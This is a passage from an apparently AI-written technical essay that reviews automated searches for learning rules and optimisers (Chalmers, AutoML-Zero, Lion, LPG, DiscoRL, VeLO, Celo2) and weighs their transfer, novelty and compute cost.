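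Researchers also disagree about what the orbitofrontal cortex does. A study of rats by Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) concluded that value representations in this region drive learning rather than choice. Matthew Botvinick also helped develop the prefrontal theory. In the mouse experiment, silencing the region between trials reduced the influence of recent rewards, which fits a role in learning. Silencing it only in the seconds before a choice had a similar effect, which is harder to reconcile with the rat study's conclusion. Even if other areas make the choices, the orbitofrontal cortex could still be part of a fast learner if it uses its activity to learn from each result.

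Evolution may instead have built most of the fast learner directly. The mice with impaired synaptic strengthening learned more slowly, but they did learn. That could be because the block was incomplete, because other regions took over, or because mice are born with much of what they need to follow changing rewards and only have to adapt it to the spouts. The existing experiments don't measure how much of the fast algorithm is innate.

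### Evolution as a third loop

The outer loop in the prefrontal theory is dopamine learning within one animal's life, rather than evolution. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't show that natural selection designed the fast learning algorithm. Selection would only have had to provide a recurrent network, a reward signal and the slow learning rule. This is encouraging for engineers, who already have recurrent networks and slow reinforcement learning rules, though they would still need a good range of tasks. The theory doesn't explain how evolution arrived at the slow rule.

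Miconi combined all three levels in the experiment with evolved 70-neuron networks described at the start. He points out that meta-learning research has produced two kinds of model. In one, reinforcement learning trains a network whose activity then learns, as in the prefrontal theory. In the other, simulated evolution shapes a network whose connections then learn. Changes to connections are the outer loop of the first kind and the inner loop of the second, so the two fit together:

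| Loop | What it repeats | What it learns | Where the result is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Time steps | The two stimuli on this trial | Activity |
| Lifetime | 400 trials of one task | What the task requires | Plastic connections |
| Evolution | Lifetimes | How to learn a task | Innate connection strengths and plasticity |

The task that Miconi withheld from evolution, judging whether two stimuli match, is equivalent to a two-trial version of Harlow's puzzle. Suppose the experimenter always uses the same two objects, A and B, and lifts one of them while the monkey watches. The first stimulus is 1 for A and 0 for B. The second is 1 if there is food under the object and 0 if there isn't. The monkey then has to choose the object with the food:

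| Object lifted | Food under it? | Stimuli | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1, 1 | A |
| A | No | 1, 0 | B |
| B | Yes | 0, 1 | B |
| B | No | 0, 0 | A |

The right choice is A exactly when the two stimuli match. Miconi's evolved networks learned this matching task over 400 trials, and so learned how to solve each new instance of the puzzle, as Harlow's monkeys did. Miconi also withheld three other tasks in turn, and the networks learned each of them more easily than matching.

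Miconi could not reliably tell from the activity of an unevolved network whether the two stimuli matched. With evolved networks he could, even though matching had played no part in selection. Learning over the 400 trials then made this information more stable around the moment when the network had to answer. Evolved networks needed only small changes to their connections to learn the task. In one typical run, the plastic parts of the connections ended between −0.11 and 0.11, while the innate strengths ranged from −1.60 to 1.77.

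Miconi then repeated the experiment without plasticity, so the networks had to learn through activity alone. They failed to learn either the 14 training tasks or a withheld one. He concludes that his model needs all three loops. Other learning systems may not need them. Wang and colleagues' networks learned bandits through activity alone, and large language models learn many kinds of task that way. Miconi's networks were small, and each had to retain what it had learned for 20,000 time steps. Plastic connections may be better than activity at storing information for a long time, which was also Byrnes's reason for expecting an AGI to keep changing its weights.

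The model leaves out learning that carries over from one task to the next, which matters a great deal in animals. Each network learns one task and then starts again from its innate state. Miconi suggests adding a loop for experience accumulated over a lifetime, which would bring the model closer to Harlow's monkeys, who already knew about objects and food when the experiment began. His outer loop also had less to discover than evolution did, because Miconi supplied both the reward signal and an existing learning rule that imitates dopamine's effect on synapses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a search could find the rule itself.

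## Whether searches have found better learning rules than people have

Miconi wrote his networks' learning rule himself, and evolution only adjusted how the networks used it. Other researchers have searched for the rule itself. Their results can be judged by whether the rule is new, whether it works on tasks unlike those used in the search, and whether it beats the best hand-made rule. A search that rediscovers a known rule still shows that searching can work, but a developer has little reason to run a search unless it finds a better rule than people can already write.

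### Rediscovering the delta rule

David Chalmers ran one of the earliest of these searches two decades before he wrote *The Singularity*, and described it in *The Evolution of Learning* (1990). His networks had inputs connected directly to an output, and each had to learn to sort input patterns into two classes. The rule for changing a connection's weight w could use four numbers: the input's activity a, the network's output o, the correct answer t, and w itself. Chalmers let the change be any weighted sum of these four numbers and their six pairwise products:

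Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

Chalmers encoded the learning rule's eleven coefficients in a 35-bit genome. To score a genome, he used its rule to train new networks on a set of tasks, typically 20, and measured their remaining errors. He evolved a population of 40 genomes for 1,000 generations.

Some runs arrived at the delta rule, which engineers had been using since 1960, or at a close variant of it. The delta rule is

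Δw = ηa(t − o),

where η is the learning rate. If the input is 1, the right answer is 1 and the network outputs 0.3, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the weight by 0.35. Multiplying out the brackets gives η(at − ao). In Chalmers's formula, k₉ is then positive, k₈ is equally large and negative, and the other coefficients inside the brackets are zero. A run tried at most 40,000 of about 34 billion genomes, so blind guessing would rarely have found it.

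Chalmers also tested evolved rules on tasks withheld from evolution. Rules evolved on only a few tasks did badly on the withheld tasks, while rules evolved on about 20 did nearly as well as on the original tasks. The search therefore found a rule that carried over to similar tasks, but it was neither new nor better than the rules people already had.

### Formulas and programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) started their search with much less. Evolution began with empty programs and inserted, removed or changed basic mathematical operations. Each candidate was a short program with separate parts for setting up the memory, making predictions and learning from the answers. On small image classification tasks, the search found linear models, then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then refinements such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the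 weights over time. The best program distinguished between pairs of image categories with 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

This is an impressive amount to find from almost nothing. But people already knew most of the parts, and they have designed much better classifiers than a two-layer network. The project's main later influence was its search method, which some of the same researchers used to find the Lion optimiser.

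The search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning had started from scratch. When they started it from DQN, a well-known hand-made method, it found a loss function that people had not been using:

loss = δ² + 0.1 × Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s, and δ is the prediction error, much like the one dopamine is thought to signal. DQN minimises only δ². Its values tend to be too high because it bases its targets on the highest of several noisy estimates, and the extra term pushes them down. The search used simple control problems and grid worlds, but the loss it found also did better than DQN on several Atari games, so it passes the test of unfamiliar tasks. However, DQN was no longer the best hand-made method by 2021, and Co-Reyes and colleagues noted that their loss resembled recent hand-made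 remedies for overestimated values.

Lion, published by Chen, Liang and colleagues in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), has had more practical use. It is an optimiser, the part of training that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The search started from existing hand-made optimisers and still had to evaluate 30,000 candidates in a single run, according to Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* Chen and colleagues then removed redundant steps from the winning program by hand. For each weight, Lion keeps a running average m of the gradient g:

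direction = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

Lion moves each weight by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient, apart from a small pull towards zero. It needs less memory than Adam, the usual hand-made choice, because Adam keeps a second running average to scale each step. Earlier optimisers had also used the sign of a running average, but not Lion's combination of two different averaging rates.

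Chen and colleagues reported that Lion saved a large amount of computation in training image models and performed as well as or better than Adam on language models. Google used Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements, and MosaicML used it to train the language model MPT-7B. However, Kaddour and colleagues (*No Train No Gain*, 2023) trained the language models BERT and T5 with a fixed amount of computation and found that Lion had no advantage over a baseline whose learning rate had fully decayed by the end of training. Lion is at least a serious competitor to the best hand-made optimisers, unlike any of the earlier results.

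### Learning rules stored in neural networks

A search can also store the learning rule in the weights of a neural network, which can express rules that would be hard to write as a formula. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes one such rule, the learned policy gradient (LPG), stored in a network with about 200,000 parameters. The network takes in short stretches of an agent's experience, including rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and a vector of predictions that the agent makes at each step. It then determines how the agent should change its behaviour and its predictions.

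Oh and colleagues searched for a learning rule without specifying what an agent's predictions should mean. In hand-made methods, predictions usually estimate future reward. The search found an alternative, along with a way to update earlier predictions from later ones. It ran 960 agents in parallel, for about ten billion steps in total, in simple worlds such as small grids. The resulting rule could then train agents to play Atari games, although the search had included nothing like them. That is unusually good transfer, but the researchers claimed only "non-trivial performance" on Atari, which is a much weaker claim than beating the best hand-made rules.

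In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) let a single agent discover its own objective as it learned. Their method adapts the objective to that agent's environment, whereas LPG produces a fixed rule that other agents can reuse.

Two years later, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* that searches with so little built-in structure had not yet succeeded. They kept most of PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning methods, and searched only for a new drift function, the part that penalises large changes in behaviour.

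Suppose an action turned out better than expected by A = 1, and an update makes it r times as likely as before. Without a penalty, the update's credit is rA, which keeps growing as the action becomes more likely. PPO's drift function is a penalty that, at its usual setting, cancels any credit gained beyond r = 1.2. At r = 1.5, the penalty is 0.3, so the credit stays at 1.2.

Lu and colleagues replaced this function with a small network whose seven inputs are all calculated from r and A. The network started out close to PPO's function. To satisfy the theory, the penalty could never be negative and had to be zero and flat at r = 1. After the search, they studied the shape the network had learned and wrote a simple formula with the same main features, which became the final algorithm. They reported that both the network and the formula achieved state-of-the-art results on simulated robots in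 Brax and transferred to unfamiliar settings.

### How DiscoRL works

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind returned to the more open kind of search with DiscoRL. A neural network called the meta-network serves as the learning rule, and the search adjusts it while it trains a large population of agents. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Each agent acts in its own environment. It outputs the probabilities of its possible actions, along with several sets of predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning.
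2. The meta-network reads what happened and sets targets for the action probabilities and for the predictions without assigned meaning.
3. The agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The researchers measure how well the updated agents perform, calculate how each parameter of the meta-network affected that performance, and adjust the parameters accordingly.

The calculation in step 4 produces a meta-gradient, the derivative of a learner's later performance with respect to the settings of its learning rule. In the notation used earlier, an update with rule φ turns the agent's weights θ into θ′, which then produce performance J. The chain rule gives

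dJ/dφ = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dφ.

For example, let θ be a single number whose ideal value is 10, and let the rule move it a fraction φ of the way there:

θ′ = θ + φ(10 − θ), J = −(10 − θ′)²

If θ = 0 and φ = 0.1, then θ′ = 1 and J = −81. Raising θ′ improves J at a rate of 2 × (10 − 1) = 18, and raising φ increases θ′ at a rate of 10, so the meta-gradient is 18 × 10 = 180. Because it is positive, φ should go up, and raising φ to 0.2 does improve J to −64.

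DiscoRL does the same for every parameter of the meta-network. The meta-network has about 754,000 parameters, according to asystemoffields, the outside developer of *disco-torch*, a version of the released code. Each round of the search therefore provides far more guidance than comparing two candidates would.

The meta-network has two kinds of memory. One processes each stretch of experience backwards, so that later rewards can affect the targets for earlier actions. The other carries information from update to update throughout an agent's life, and few hand-made rules have anything like it.

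The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Oh and colleagues improved it on 57 Atari games and called the result Disco57. They froze it and used it to train new agents on two collections of tasks that had not been part of the search: ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated, and DMLab-30, which is set in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both collections to the search, which produced Disco103, named after its 103 environments. They tested both rules on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban.

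DiscoRL reportedly beat or matched the state of the art on several of these benchmarks, and it improved as the search used more environments and more experience. It also worked for agents much larger than those in the search. Some of the agents' unlabelled predictions anticipated large rewards and how uncertain the agent would be about its future actions. On this evidence, DiscoRL passes all three tests, and it is the only search for a complete reinforcement learning rule covered here that does.

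### Independent tests of Disco103

Google DeepMind released Disco103's parameters, so other researchers can use the rule without repeating the search. In November 2026, Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared it with DQN on six games designed by people. Each method trained five agents per game for 4 million steps, and these were the average scores:

| Game | DiscoRL with a random meta-network | Disco103 | DQN |
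|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six games. Disco103 did better on Seaquest, but the difference was small compared with the variation between agents. The last four games are Atari games that were also used in the search for Disco103, so it might have been expected to do well on them.

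Gaspard's agents were small and read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. Oh and colleagues discovered Disco103 using larger networks that learned from images and trained for much longer. Gaspard's results show that Disco103 isn't a reliable replacement for hand-made rules in small projects, but they don't contradict the claims about large agents.

Luo (2026) also found mixed results in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, a September preprint. Luo tested Disco103 mostly on small games such as Catch, in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. In a version that never restarts, Disco103 earned 94% of the best possible reward rate, compared with 77% for DQN. But in a task that required following a moving target, Disco103 scored 73%, compared with 96% for DQN.

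One of Luo's experiments shows how a comparison like this can mislead. Halfway through training on Catch, he swapped the effects of the actions. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, by 0.52 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. But DQN was still learning from 100,000 stored steps, many of them from before the swap. When Luo gave it a store of the same size as Disco103's, DQN did slightly better than Disco103, by 0.09. When he emptied DQN's store at the moment of the swap, its lead grew to 0.32. The learned rule's apparent advantage came from the difference in how much old experience each system kept.

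Luo also used limited computation to try Disco103 on Pong, another of the Atari games used in the search. None of the 30 runs improved by even two points. After a million steps, the first layer of the agents' networks did not respond to a set of test images. This looks like a problem with the training setup, so the result is probably weak evidence about the rule itself, but it suggests that the rule is not easy to use outside the laboratory that made it.

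In the search, each agent was alone in its environment, so working with partners who are also learning is a harder test of transfer. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a navigation task, MAPPO led after about 130,000 steps, but Disco103 led after a million. In Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The MAPPO agents did worse with unfamiliar partners because they had settled into rigid habits and often blocked each other. The two systems also differed in network size and in how they reused experience, so the learning rule may not explain the whole difference.

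These tests support the claim that Disco103 can train agents on tasks that were not used to develop it. They don't settle whether it beats the best hand-made rules, because nearly all the tests used small agents and DQN dates from the 2010s. The strongest evidence that Disco103 beats the state of the art still comes from the people who built it.

### New rules and unfamiliar tasks

Some search methods may be better than others at producing rules that transfer. Goldie and colleagues compared several on the same components of reinforcement learning, including LPG, the drift function and OPEN, an optimiser whose inputs include signs that parts of a network have stopped learning. In most cases, they first used evolution to train a neural network as the component, then tried copying it into another network or approximating it with a formula. They also tried asking a language model for candidate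 algorithms instead of training a network.

Neural networks were practically the only option for rules with many inputs. Searches for formulas worked for the drift function, which has seven inputs, but did poorly for an optimiser with eight. Copying a learned rule into a fresh network of the same size sometimes improved its results on new tasks with little extra computation, perhaps because the copy lost some details that suited only the original tasks.

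The most flexible rules were also prone to overfitting. One version of OPEN did very well on the four small Atari-like games used to find it, but on other tasks it did worse than a language model's proposal that was nearly identical to Adam. Similarly, the candidate drift functions that transferred best stayed close to PPO and did worse on the original tasks. People developed Adam and PPO through use on many different problems, whereas these searches used only a few environments. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL improved with more environments, which fits this explanation.

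The comparison has two weaknesses. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the cost, so some differences could be luck. They also tuned the learning rates of the Adam-like optimisers separately for each new environment, which helped those optimisers somewhat on tasks that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

### How much people put into the search space

Byrnes's objection to Co-Reyes and colleagues, that their search only filled a gap in a human design, applies to all of these results. But the size of the gap varies a great deal:

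| Search | What people supplied | What the search supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | The network, the four signals and their products | 35 bits of coefficients |
| AutoML-Zero | Basic operations and the division into three parts | A complete program for a small learner |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | The whole agent except its loss, and DQN as one starting point | A loss function of at most 104 bits |
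| LPG | The agent's basic design and the inputs to the rule | How to change behaviour and predictions |
| Lu and colleagues | PPO except for its drift function | The shape of that function |
| Lion | Gradients and existing optimisers as a starting point | A new way to turn gradients into steps |
| DiscoRL | Estimates of future reward, stored experience and the optimiser | Targets for behaviour and for unlabelled predictions |

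The objection is convincing for the searches by Chalmers, Co-Reyes and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues. Chalmers's formula contained the delta rule because he chose to include products of two signals. Lion's search was less constrained but started from optimisers that already worked. AutoML-Zero is the best counterexample, since its designers supplied neither neural networks nor gradient descent. But much of the search had to go into reinventing them, and the resulting learner was too small to compete with modern methods.

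DiscoRL is harder to classify. Its agents also estimate the future reward from each action, but people fixed what this estimate means and had the agents learn it with an established method called Retrace. DiscoRL's search, unlike LPG's, therefore did not have to discover the idea of estimating future reward. People also supplied the store of past experience, a slowly changing copy of the agent that steadies learning, the Adam optimiser and the discount on later rewards.

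These parts are not enough by themselves. As a baseline, Gaspard trained agents with DiscoRL's standard machinery and a meta-network that still had its random starting parameters. On 16 artificial games, they did no better on average than agents that chose actions at random, so the search supplied something essential. Nobody has yet shown how much better the discovered rule is than a simple hand-written rule with access to the same estimates and stored experience. The code released as Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) includes two standard hand-made rules in the same framework, so researchers could run at least a small version of that test.

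In Luo's experiments, Disco103's ability to cope with very small rewards depended partly on something the search discovered and partly on something engineers provided. On Catch, the rule still learned well when he multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When he reset the meta-network's long-term memory to zero after each update, the rule needed rewards at least as large as the original ones. Freezing the running averages that engineers had built into the system also narrowed the range, but by less.

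Byrnes's other test was whether people understand the result, and nobody can explain Disco103 the way Co-Reyes and colleagues explained their loss. Luo had to reset, freeze and transplant Disco103's memory to learn what the memory was for, much as neuroscientists study a brain by interfering with it. Disco103 also holds much more information than Byrnes expected a search to supply. Its 754,000 parameters take up 24 million bits when stored at 32 bits each. Even compressed a thousandfold, they would take up about 230 times the 104 bits he counted for Co-Reyes and colleagues.

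I think this makes DiscoRL the best evidence so far against Byrnes's view that people will write and understand the learning algorithm. It doesn't refute his view, because DiscoRL's designers know that each agent learns by trial and error from reward, and they chose the machinery that makes this possible. The alternative Byrnes had in mind was a black box whose makers don't even know that it uses reinforcement learning.

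People also chose the tasks used to find Disco103, all of which were games that someone had designed. Gaspard tried to do without this help by running DiscoRL's search on games made from random neural networks. In each game, one network determines how the agent's actions change a list of 32 numbers, and others determine the reward. He kept 16 games on which an ordinary learner could beat simple patterns of actions. The resulting rule improved on the random meta-network in all 16, in four new games of the same kind and in all six human-designed games, so the search had found something general. It still scored below DQN on all six human-designed games and beat Disco103 only on Breakout. Gaspard's search used about 1/150 as much experience as the one that produced Disco57, so it isn't clear whether the low scores came from using random games or from too short a search.

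## What an automated search costs and what makes it cheaper

Cost limits most searches like Gaspard's. Goldie and colleagues point out that meta-learning experiments can require thousands of TPU-months, where a TPU-month is a month's work by one of Google's machine learning chips. The formula for the cost of Miconi's experiment applies to engineered searches too, if we merge generations and population into a single count of candidates:

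total computation = candidates × computation per trial.

### The same search at two scales

Suppose a developer wants to compare 1,000 learning algorithms for language models. Testing each one in a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take 5×10^29 FLOP in total. That is 200 billion times less than the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP, but as much as 1,000 of the largest known training runs. Waiting for bigger compute budgets doesn't help much. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a single run would reach 5×10^29 FLOP in a little over four years, but by then the developer would want to know which algorithm works best at that size, and testing all 1,000 would again take 1,000 times the compute of a single run.

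At one millionth of the scale, each trial takes 5×10^20 FLOP and the whole search takes 5×10^23, a thousandth of one Grok 4 run. Any large AI company could afford that. The search's feasibility therefore depends on whether the algorithm that performs best at small scale also performs best at large scale.

It may not. Imagine two learning rules whose avoidable loss falls steadily as computation grows. Rule A's loss is s^−0.05 and rule B's is 1.2 × s^−0.07, where s is the size of the run relative to the smallest trial:

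| Size of run (s) | Loss with rule A | Loss with rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Rule B is better at full size, but a search that keeps only the winners of the smallest trials would discard it.

A developer could test candidate rules in stages, with 1,000 at a millionth of full size, the best 100 at a ten-thousandth and the best 10 at a hundredth. Together, the three stages would use about 11% of the compute of one full run. The first cut is the weak point, because later stages can't recover a rule that has been dropped. Testing every candidate at two small sizes would help. Between the first two rows of the table, A's loss falls by 21% and B's by 28%, so B may overtake A at a larger size. But this method works only if the trend continues, and small tests show no trend for an ability that appears only in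 large models or after long training.

### How much one trial reveals

A search can save resources by using fewer on each trial or by learning more from each one. A pass-or-fail result gives one bit of information if both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. If one candidate in 1,000 passes, a trial gives about 0.011 bits on average, because the searcher could have predicted nearly every result.

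A meta-gradient like DiscoRL's tells the search far more, although many of its 754,000 separate corrections are noisy or redundant.

A meta-gradient is difficult to use because it has to be calculated backwards through every update the learner made. A model with a billion parameters, trained with an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each, has a state of about 12 gigabytes. Storing that state for each of 100,000 updates would take 1.2 petabytes. Recomputing some of the states instead of storing them saves memory but takes more computation. The meta-gradient can also become too large or too small to use. If each update multiplies the effect of a small change by 1.01, the effect grows by a factor of about 10^43 over 10,000 updates, while at 0.99 it almost disappears.

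Researchers therefore usually cut the history into short windows and work backwards through one window at a time. This makes the meta-gradient practical to compute but biased, because it leaves out any effect that a change to the rule has after the window ends.

*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reduced the memory and running time needed for each window. A meta-gradient is a derivative of a calculation that already contains derivatives, since every update of the learner uses a gradient. Standard software runs one backward pass through another and stores the intermediate results of both. Kemaev and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that part of it runs forwards, carrying the derivative along instead of storing what a backward pass would need. The result is the same because the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter. In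 a representative setting, memory use fell by up to 95% and running time by 25%. Oh and colleagues used this method in the search that produced DiscoRL. It makes larger learners practical but helps less with longer lifetimes, because computation still grows in proportion to the number of updates in the window.

Evolution strategies change the rule's parameters slightly at random, run the learner, and test whether the result improves, without working backwards. In the one-parameter example used earlier to explain DiscoRL, the meta-gradient at φ = 0.1 was 180. An evolution strategy might run the learner at φ = 0.11 and φ = 0.09, which give J = −79.21 and J = −82.81. Dividing the difference, 3.6, by the 0.02 between the two settings also gives 180.

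Estimating the slope from pairs of runs is as good as a meta-gradient when there is only one parameter. With 754,000 parameters, each pair measures the slope in only one random direction, so the estimate is very noisy unless the search averages over many pairs. But memory doesn't grow with the length of the run, and thousands of computers can each run a few learners independently.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to update the rule after every window without the usual bias. Each randomly changed copy keeps running from one window to the next, and the method keeps a running total of all the random changes that copy has received. It then weighs each new result by that total, so that a change made early gets credit for effects that show up much later. For a lifetime of T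 steps, windows of K steps and N copies, their comparison of methods comes to this:

| Method | Computation per update of the rule | Memory | Ignores effects beyond the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full meta-gradient | T steps forwards and back | Grows with T | No |
| Meta-gradient in windows | K steps forwards and back | Grows with K | Yes |
| Evolution strategy, whole lifetimes | N × T steps forwards | Grows with N | No |
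| Evolution strategy in windows | N × K steps forwards | Grows with N | Yes |
| Persistent evolution strategy | N × K steps forwards | Grows with N | No |

The persistent version is still noisy. Because the rule changes partway through a learner's life, each learner's current state also comes partly from older versions of the rule. Vicol and colleagues say that only restarting the whole lifetime for each update would eliminate this problem, which often takes too much compute.

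### Why short trials favour fast starters

The bias from short trials has a consistent direction. Suppose a learner has to bring two numbers, x and y, to zero, and its loss is ½(x² + 0.01y²). It starts with y = 10 and with x about 1 away from zero. The loss curves steeply in x and hardly at all in y, and the learner's measurements of the slope in x are noisy, with a variance of 1. These are the expected losses under two ways of setting the learning rate:

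| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1 for 290 steps, then 0.1 for 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The low learning rate quickly reduces the loss by averaging out the noise in x, but y barely moves. With the high rate, x keeps jumping around while y makes steady progress, and a few small steps at the end settle x. A search that scored learners after 10 steps would choose the low rate, even though its loss after 300 steps is more than three times that of the high rate.

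In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) analysed a problem of this kind with 1,000 dimensions and then found the same bias in real neural networks. Even with trials of 100 steps, typical at the time, the search chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. The bias occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature. In their model, choosing the best next step each time is also best in the long run if there is no noise, or if curvature and noise are the same in every direction.

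Longer trials don't always justify the extra computation, though. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) describes experiments in which training lasted only 200 or 1,000 steps, short enough to differentiate through all of it. On some small datasets, this gave substantially better final results than using short windows, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the results were about the same.

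### Architecture search and inherited weights

Architecture search, the first of Clune's three pillars, shows how quickly the computation needed for a search can fall. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained 12,800 candidate networks for image classification, using 800 graphics processors for about four weeks. Most of that computation went into training each candidate from random weights, and they then discarded the trained weights.

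A year later, Hieu Pham and colleagues let the candidates share weights. They trained one large network that contained every candidate, and tested each design by switching on its connections, using the weights they already had. Their search took less than 16 hours on a single processor. Zoph and Le's had used tens of thousands of times as much processor time, though on older processors.

When candidates share weights, every design has to fit inside one large network, so the search can't find a design that the network doesn't include. The shared weights are also a compromise between many designs, and a design that performs well with them may not be the best once it has trained alone.

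In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search method contributed to these results. They tried designs at random and stopped the poor ones early. On both an image task and a language task, this did at least as well as Pham's method. Random choice combined with shared weights did better still. People had evidently designed search spaces in which most networks were fairly good, so a search method could add little. This is a reason to compare every search for learning rules with random candidates from the same space. For the same reason, the drop in computing doesn't indicate how much a search would need in a space where good candidates are rare.

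### VeLO

The largest search for an optimiser so far took the opposite approach, using a great deal of compute in the hope of finding a general one. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months, spread over 1,000 to 4,000 chips for four weeks, to train a neural network that takes a model's gradients as input and outputs a change to each weight. The team applied an evolution strategy to complete training runs because they wanted to reward a low loss at the end of training, though they knew that short windows would be much more efficient. To reduce the compute needed, they chose quick tasks more often than slow ones and gradually lengthened the runs. Each update still required 10,000 to 40,000 tasks.

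Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test problems, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. But it began to fall behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and very few of its training tasks had been even a twentieth of that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-made optimiser. Its performance also deteriorated on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, the longest used during the search.

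Independent tests were less favourable. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-made optimisers at their default settings on four standard problems, and no optimiser was consistently best. On ImageNet, VeLO's training loss was more than twice Adam's, but its loss on new images was the lowest. VeLO also requires the number of training steps in advance, and Rezk and colleagues found that users have to tune this number like a setting. Reducing it by a quarter helped VeLO reach the training target on one problem and made it miss the target on another.

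The economic case for such a search is that many users share the cost. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the compute used to train VeLO at about ten times GPT-3's, or roughly 3×10^24 FLOP. An optimiser that cut the compute for one training run the size of Grok 4's by 10% would save more than 15 times that amount. But VeLO failed on large models, where nearly all of the possible savings are.

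### Learned optimisers after VeLO

Later searches have used far less compute. *Celo* (2025) describes an optimiser that took 24 GPU-hours to find. Celo2 took 4.5, about 650,000 times fewer chip-hours than VeLO, though the chips differ. Moudgil and colleagues searched for Celo2 on four tasks in which a small network classifies images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The training runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps, and the search used persistent evolution strategies in windows of 50 steps. They then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task they describe as a million times larger than those in the search. Celo2 did better on this task than VeLO and a tuned version of Adam called AdamW, and was competitive with Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser.

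This looks like strong evidence that small-scale winners can win at large scale, but Celo2's search had less to find than VeLO's. Celo2 learns only the direction of each update and leaves its size to the user, who in most of the tests tried seven learning rates and kept the best. The original Celo also learned a schedule for the size, and Moudgil and colleagues blame that schedule for Celo's failure on large tasks. Their explanation agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding, since short trials choose step size worst. Celo2 also borrows an operation from Muon that evens out each update across directions. People needed large tests to discover which parts don't transfer before they could take them out of the search.

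Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, addressed long training runs more directly. Their method, ELO, saves a learner's state at its lowest loss, just before progress stalls or the loss rises, and often starts the next trial from there instead of from random weights. The search then spends more of its time on the late stages of training, where learned optimisers tend to fail. Reusing saved states made the search unstable when used alone, so Huang and colleagues had the learned optimiser imitate a hand-made one at first, then gradually relaxed that requirement. The search took less than 7 GPU-hours. The version built on Celo2 beat tuned AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters it still beat Celo2, but Muon performed best.

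*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) describes a search that used even less compute, 0.87 GPU-hours. The optimiser it produced only decides how to mix averages of recent and older gradients, using one set of weights for up to 256 parameters at once. The search used networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters and runs of 160 steps, but the optimiser kept working for 100,000 steps on a small language model. On a second small language model, its loss was 0.4% lower than Adam's. When it controlled every parameter of that second model, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam, so a gain of this size would not justify the extra time. Choi and colleagues also left the competing optimisers at their default settings.

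| Optimiser | Cost of the search | Largest language model tested | Result on that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion parameters | Worse than an untuned hand-made optimiser |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion parameters | Better than AdamW, competitive with Muon |
| Celo2 with ELO | Under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion parameters | Better than Celo2, worse than Muon |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.87 GPU-hours | A small test model | Slightly better than untuned Adam, but slower |

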